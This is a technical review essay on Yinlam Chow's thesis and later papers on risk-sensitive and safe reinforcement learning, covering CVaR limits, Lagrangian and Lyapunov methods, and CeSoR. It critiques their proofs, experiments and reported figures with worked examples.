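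To guarantee stability, Chow first computes offline a region of states, a linear control rule that keeps the system inside it under every disturbance, and a final cost that accounts for what happens beyond the planning horizon. Each online plan must end in this region. He proves that if the first planning problem has a solution, all later ones do too, and the controlled system is risk-sensitively stable. The risk envelope has to be a polytope, a flat-sided set with finitely many corners. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so the worst distribution is always at a corner and the computer has to check only the corners.

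The first experiment uses a system with three equally likely disturbances. Its one-step risk is the expected cost plus c times the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean. As c rises from almost 0 to 1, with 100 simulated runs at each setting, the reported cost rises 17%, from 2.59 to 3.03, while dispersion above the mean falls from 0.281 to 0.115. The reported cost is labeled a risk in the table but an average in the text, so some of the increase may come from the larger weight c puts on costs above the mean.

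In another test, a simulated car follows one that brakes abruptly. The risk-averse controller raises the mean cost from 424 to 451 and lowers its standard deviation from 12.7 to 9.6.

The comparison with an earlier risk-averse controller by Bernardini and Bemporad is less convincing. Chow reports an average cost of 83.0 for his controller and 90.3 for theirs over 100 runs, and says this "clearly demonstrates" the advantages of his method. But the standard deviations are 78 and 98, so the difference of 7.3 is well within sampling error unless both controllers faced the same disturbances.

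Looking further ahead improves the results but quickly becomes impractical. In a system with six equally likely disturbances and CVaR at α = 0.75, the results were:

| Steps planned ahead | Risk cost | Online time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (offline rule only) | 4.016 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.882 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.686 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.105 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.898 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 0.676 | 499 |
| 6 | 0.440 | 7,503 |

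With a horizon of six steps, the controller has to plan for 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences of disturbances and takes about two hours to choose one action. The costs for horizons of four or more steps come from only five runs each.

Replanning also weakens the case for nested risk. Each plan is consistent within its own horizon, but the next plan covers different stages and may depart from it. At the end of Chapter 3, Chow writes that policies from these objectives are "always guaranteed to be rational and time-consistent". *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Singh, Chow and colleagues, 2017), the later journal version of the chapter, qualifies this claim. It says that predictive control "is not guaranteed to be time consistent" over an infinite run and only approximates a consistent solution. The stability theorem does not depend on consistency between plans.

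### A risk allowance

Chapter 5 moves nested risk from the objective to a constraint. The planner minimises expected cost while keeping the nested risk of a second cost D below a limit d. Chow adds the remaining allowance, which he calls the risk-to-go, to the state. At each step the planner chooses an action and an allowance d′(x′) for every possible next state, subject to

D(x, a) + γρ(d′(x′)) ≤ d.

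For example, suppose there is no discounting, the allowance is 3 and the current step uses 1 of it, leaving 2. Two next states are equally likely, and ρ is CVaR at α = 0.8. The planner may give both states an allowance of 2, or give one state 1 and the other 2.6, since 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 2.6 = 2. The second choice is useful if taking risk saves more money in the state with the larger allowance. A separate calculation first finds the smallest allowance each state can meet.

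The value V(x, d) is the lowest expected cost from state x with allowance d. Theorem 5.3.2 gives a Bellman equation for it:

V(x, d) = min over a and d′ of [ C(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′|x, a) V(x′, d′(x′)) ].

This avoids the error in Chapter 2, because the planner chooses both the actions and the allowances, and no adversary appears in the equation for V. However, the equation selects a definite action, while the thesis also allows policies that choose at random. Suppose a single decision offers C = 0 with D = 1, or C = 1 with D = 0, and the expected value of D must not exceed 0.5. Tossing a fair coin meets this limit and makes the expected value of C 0.5, but the equation gives 1. The theorem should therefore cover only policies that do not randomise.

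The allowance can take any value in a range, so Chow divides the range into a grid. On a problem with three states and two actions, the calculation takes 20.6 seconds per stage with 5 grid regions, 3,306 with 100 and 14,573 with 150. Between 100 and 150 regions, the time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of regions, as expected, because the planner considers every combination of three next allowances at every current allowance. Chow describes this growth as exponential in the fineness of the grid, but the exponential growth is in the number of states, since each one adds another allowance to choose. He also proposes interpolating between grid points and promises experiments that show faster convergence, but the experiments section tests only the grid.

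### Should robots prefer consistent risk?

Several later authors favor consistency. Singh and colleagues argue that it is desirable in automatic controllers, whether or not human preferences are consistent. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) calls it a key attribute of dynamic risk measures.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone also recommend nested risk. They add that a robot's decision should not depend on scenarios that can no longer occur, a condition that the three-option example violates. But they concede that nesting has "a conceptual cost", because its results are harder to interpret. They explain risk as the deposit an imagined certification agency would demand before letting a robot operate. This explanation fits a static risk of the total cost well, but for a nested risk, the agency would have to recalculate the deposit at every step, and today's deposit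 would have to cover the risk of a larger one tomorrow.

The conservatism of nesting also causes trouble in later work. Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, use nested risk to plan a rover's route without discounting. They state that the total risk is finite whenever every policy has some chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. This is false if, for example, each step adds a penalty of 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1. The expected total penalty is 10, but nested CVaR at α = 0.5 counts only the worst half of outcomes at each step. The rover never reaches the goal in those outcomes, so the total risk is infinite. The discounting in Chow's Chapter 5 keeps the total risk finite.

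In the newest reply, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) question the value of time consistency as a criterion. They point out that whether a policy is consistent depends on which risk measures are used to evaluate it at later stages. The natural choice is a set of one-step measures that reproduce the static risk when nested. Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of costs, such a set exists only for the expectation and the worst case, and therefore not for CVaR.

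Shapiro and Li then reverse the problem by starting with a policy that no other policy beats in every outcome and constructing later risk measures under which it is time-consistent. The construction compares policies only on outcomes where the given policy does at least as well as the alternative. Because the later measures can be chosen so freely, a planner could call many policies consistent, including ones that started from a static risk.

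## Limits on risk, from the thesis to Google

Chapter 3 limits tail risk, as Chapter 5 does, but it uses static CVaR, and its algorithms learn from simulated runs instead of using known transition probabilities. They minimise the expected total of a cost C while keeping the CVaR of the total of a cost D at or below a limit d. C and D may be the same cost. Chow also covers a version with a chance constraint on D. At DeepMind he applied the limit to expected cost instead.

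### A price on violations

Chow uses a Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective at a price λ:

E[C] + λ( w + E[(D − w)₊]/α − d ).

When w equals the VaR of D, the expression in brackets equals CVaR minus the limit. If α = 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.1, each unit of D above w adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the cost of a run.

The policy is a formula with adjustable parameters that gives the probability of each action. In every round, the algorithm runs the current policy many times and makes three adjustments:

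- The VaR estimate w rises if more than a fraction α of the runs have D above w, and falls if fewer do.
- The policy parameters change so that runs with a high value of C + λ(D − w)₊/α become less likely.
- The price λ rises if the estimated CVaR is above d and falls if it is below, but never drops below zero.

All the step sizes shrink over time, but at different rates. The steps for λ become negligible relative to those for the policy, which become negligible relative to those for the VaR estimate w. In effect, w settles before the policy has moved much, and the policy settles before λ has moved much. The convergence proof can therefore treat the slower quantities as fixed when analyzing the faster ones.

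Theorem 3.3.2 shows that the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum, which no small change can improve without exceeding the limit. The theorem assumes that every run ends within a fixed number of steps and that some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit. It doesn't rule out violations during training. The policy can exceed the limit by a wide margin while the penalty for doing so is still too low, which is harmless in a simulator but could damage a physical robot.

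How cautious the policy should be also depends on the costs incurred so far. Chow's actor-critic algorithms, which learn an estimate of future costs and update the policy after every step, therefore add the unused part of w to the state. For example, suppose there is no discounting, w is 10 and the D costs are 4, 3 and 5. The added number falls from 10 to 6, then 3, then −2, and the run ends with a penalty of 2λ/α. For fixed w and λ this is an ordinary MDP, so the error in Chapter 2 doesn't arise.

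(Chow writes that some deterministic policy is optimal for the constrained problem. This is not always true, because here, as in Chapter 5, choosing at random can meet the limit at a lower expected cost. His algorithms search over randomised policies, so the mistake does not affect them.)

The convergence theorem for the actor-critic algorithms needs stronger assumptions, namely that the error in the estimated values vanishes and that the sampled states follow a discounted distribution. This distribution differs from the state frequencies produced by simply running the policy. In the journal version of the chapter, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) list a proof for states sampled by simply running the policy as future work.

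### The stopping and advertising tests

In the first experiment, a buyer has 20 steps to accept a price. The price starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.95. The limit on the CVaR of the total cost was 3 at α = 0.05, and the chance constraint allowed at most 5% of runs to cost 3 or more. Chow evaluated each trained policy on 10,000 runs.

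| Method | Limit | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, w updated every step | CVaR | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, w updated after each run | CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
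| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

All the policies trained with a limit met it. The policy-gradient version came in one unit under the CVaR limit, and Chow attributes the slack to local optimality. The actor-critic versions met the same limit with a mean cost about a third lower, so the policy-gradient version was well short of optimal. The augmented state gave the actor-critic versions no extra information, because the time step already determines how much the buyer has spent on waiting.

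Chow suggests using up the slack by combining the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one, arguing that this works because CVaR is convex. But convexity applies to averaging two costs, whereas choosing a policy at random mixes two distributions, and the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of the two CVaRs. The buyer could therefore use the risk-neutral policy in at most 41% of runs, and the mean would still be at least 1.66, well above what the actor-critic methods achieved.

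The chance-constrained actor-critic policy shows the weakness of VaR. It keeps 95% of costs at or below 2.3, but its mean cost and CVaR are both higher than those of the actor-critic policy with no limit.

The printed set-up cannot have produced these figures. In both the thesis and the journal version, the buyer pays the larger of 5 and the current price. Every purchase would then cost at least 3.07 in total, so no policy that leads to a purchase could meet the limit. Chow probably meant the smaller of the two, which makes 5 a cap on the price. But then paying 1 at the start gives a mean and a CVaR of 1, which is better than every row of the table.

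Under that reading, accepting a price of 2 costs exactly 2.000 at any step, because the discount on the price offsets the waiting costs. The CVaR-limited policy-gradient buyer therefore seems to have refused the opening price and bought after it had doubled. The VaR of 1.283 equals the cost of waiting 20 times without buying, so the simulation may also have let the buyer leave without paying. The experiment shows that the algorithms can enforce a limit, but it is poor evidence that they find good policies.

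In the second experiment, the algorithms chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps in an Adobe simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The reward was the discounted number of clicks. The reported results contradict one another. The table gives the two CVaR-limited policies positive averages over the worst 5% of runs but overall means below 0.3. A click is worth at least 0.75 after discounting, so if any of the worst 5% of runs include a click, every other run must have at least one and the mean must be above 0.7. The journal version repeats these figures and changes only the limit, from 0.12 to −0.12. These results cannot support Chow's claim that the algorithms guaranteed a minimum level of revenue.

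### One limit turned into many

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) address violations during training. They object that a Lagrangian policy is safe only in the limit, an objection that applies to Chapter 3. Their method works with a constrained MDP, in which the expected total of D must stay at or below d.

This is a weaker kind of safety than a limit on tail risk. An agent that crosses no obstacles in 95% of runs and 100 obstacles in the other 5% averages five crossings per run. It therefore meets a limit of five on the average, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100.

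The method gives every state x an allowance L(x), called a Lyapunov function after a tool that control engineers use to prove stability. The allowance at the starting state must not exceed d, and at every state the policy must satisfy

D(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x).

The allowance at the start is then at least the first cost plus the expected allowance at the next state. The same holds at each later state until the run ends, so the expected total of D is at most L(x₀), which is at most d. A policy that passes a separate check at each state therefore meets the overall limit.

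The method constructs L from a baseline policy that is already safe. Suppose the baseline has an expected total D of 2, the limit is 5 and a run lasts 30 steps on average. Spreading the spare 3 evenly gives 0.1 per step, so L(x) is the baseline's expected future D from x plus 0.1 for every expected remaining step. In each state, the new policy may use up to 0.1 more than the baseline. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next round.

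Safe policy iteration keeps every new policy within the limit and never worsens the main objective if the model is known and the calculations are exact, but it may not find the best policy. The optimality theorem assumes that the baseline is already close to an optimal policy, and checking this requires a good estimate of the distance between the two.

### A resemblance to the risk-to-go

The condition on L looks much like the one in Chapter 5 of the thesis, where the planner chose an allowance for each next state. If we replace the nested risk there with an expectation and use L(x′) as the allowance, the two conditions are the same apart from discounting. Chow and colleagues do not mention this similarity, and they cite the journal version of Chapter 3 but not the risk-to-go work, so we have no documented evidence that one condition came from the other.

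Chapter 5's method sets the allowances by searching over them, while the Lyapunov method calculates them from the baseline. For example, suppose a process enters room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a shortcut with D = 1, which saves 1 in room A and 10 in room B, and the limit on expected D is 0.5. The best plan takes the shortcut only in room B and saves 5 on average. Chapter 5's method finds this plan by giving room A an allowance of 0 and room B an allowance of 1.

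If the Lyapunov method starts from a baseline with no shortcuts and spreads the spare allowance evenly, both rooms get the same share in every round. The policy ends up taking each shortcut half the time, which saves only 2.75. This uses the whole limit, so the condition in room B prevents further improvement.

The Lyapunov method needs no augmented state and no grid of allowances. Its safety argument relies only on monotonicity and translation invariance, so it would also work for nested risk, but Chow and colleagues use only expectations. They call their optimality theorem "the first result" to connect constrained MDPs with Bellman's principle. Chapter 5 of the thesis already had a Bellman equation for limits on nested risk, which includes expected cost as a special case, although it covered only deterministic policies.

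### Results on the grid and on a robot

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent could pass through obstacles but had to keep the expected number of crossings below a limit, normally five. Safe policy iteration met the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 0.5. The Lagrangian method was usually near-optimal but began to violate the limit as obstacles became denser. Simpler methods that impose a stricter condition at each step stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the initial policy.

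On a 60-by-60 grid, safe policy iteration took about 25 minutes, with about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each. Linear programming, which finds the exact optimum, took more than two and a half hours. Its more important limitation is that it needs a known model with a manageable number of states.

For unknown models, Chow and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the quantities in the Lyapunov condition. They started from random policies, so the guarantee, which needs a safe baseline, did not cover early training. Once training had found a safe policy, later policies stayed safe in these tests. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and violated the limit more, even with a Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint) chosen by extensive search. Learning the multiplier by gradient ascent, as in Chapter 3, gave similar or worse results.

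Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extend the method to continuous actions such as motor speeds. One version adjusts the parameters of the policy network to satisfy the Lyapunov condition on average over sampled states. Some states can then exceed their allowance if others stay below theirs. The other version corrects each action separately. If the network proposes action u, the baseline action is b, the spare allowance is ε and g is the rate at which expected future D changes with the action, the corrected action is

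u − g × max(0, g·(u − b) − ε)/(g·g).

This correction is the smallest change to the action that satisfies a linear approximation of the condition. The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, which would push the action further over the limit. If g = 2, b = 0, u = 1 and ε = 0.5, the corrected action is 0.25, which uses exactly the spare 0.5. In many of the tests, correcting actions led to faster learning and fewer violations than adjusting parameters.

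Chow and colleagues describe these methods as safe throughout training, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". In simulated locomotion tasks, the Lyapunov methods soon brought D below the limit. But in simulated robot navigation, where the limit on total collision energy was 100, every method ended above it. The researchers attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and a limit that was too strict. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal before using up the limit more often than the alternatives did.

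They then ran one of the trained policies on a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. It avoided obstacles and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because the wheels slipped. The researchers did not run a competing method on the robot, so the trial shows that the policy can work outside simulation but not that the Lyapunov condition made it safer.

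### Back to the worst outcomes

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) return to CVaR, now as the objective. They point out that the usual policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α, so it can't learn good strategies that never appear among those episodes.

Their example is a maze with a short route through a guarded zone and a longer one around it. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and charges a random toll that averages 32, so the average toll on the short route is only 6.4. In the worst 5% of episodes on that route, though, the toll averages about 76. The agent loses at most 32 points for steps on the long route, which has the better CVaR. But early in training, the worst 5% of episodes are ones where the agent met a guard or never reached the goal, so the optimiser gets no data from successful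 trips on the long route.

Learning can stop if many episodes share the same worst return. The gradient weights each bad episode by how far its return falls below the α-quantile, so if all the bad returns equal the quantile, every weight is zero. In the maze, as many as 90% of episodes under the standard method reached neither the goal nor the guard and had identical returns.

According to Theorem 1, if a fraction β of outcomes share the worst return, and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most n × e^(−2N(β−α)²). With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per update, the chance is at most about one in 80 million over a million updates. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Chapter 3, where the expected-cost term uses every episode.

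The proposed algorithm, CeSoR, starts with α = 1, so that it learns from all episodes, and gradually lowers α to the target. It also runs more episodes under dangerous conditions, for example by making the guard appear more often, and reweights the results to correct for this. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05. CeSoR only approximates this sampling, and it needs some control over the training conditions.

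In tests on the maze, simulated driving and the allocation of computer servers, CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR method and achieved a higher mean and a higher CVaR. In the driving test, the risk-neutral policy had an accident and the standard CVaR policy stayed too far behind the car ahead, while CeSoR followed more closely but still safely.

This work takes up part of the agenda in Section 6.4 of the thesis, which lists three topics for future research: exploration in risk-sensitive learning, importance sampling for risk, and the relationship to safe policy improvement. CeSoR uses importance sampling, which means drawing some outcomes more often than they naturally occur and reweighting them. The journal version of Chapter 3 had also proposed it for rare, costly events. Gradually lowering α addresses a problem close to exploration, since it lets the optimiser learn from successes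 the agent has already found by chance. The Lyapunov papers come closest to the third topic, because they improve a policy step by step from a safe baseline.

### Chow's work since the thesis

Chow worked at Osaro from 2016 to 2017 and at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019 before moving to Google Research. In November 2025 the Google Research staff page still described him as a research scientist. It lists ten papers from 2020 to 2024, and only one has a title about safety. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) shares its subject and most of its authors with the second Lyapunov paper. None of the ten titles mentions risk, although the list is incomplete and omits the 2022 CVaR paper.

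Five of the ten entries are about language models or dialogue systems, including two on using reinforcement learning to manage conversations and one on training a language model to make factual, personalised recommendations. Two more are versions of the same work on recommender systems, and the remaining two cover learning in environments that change over time.
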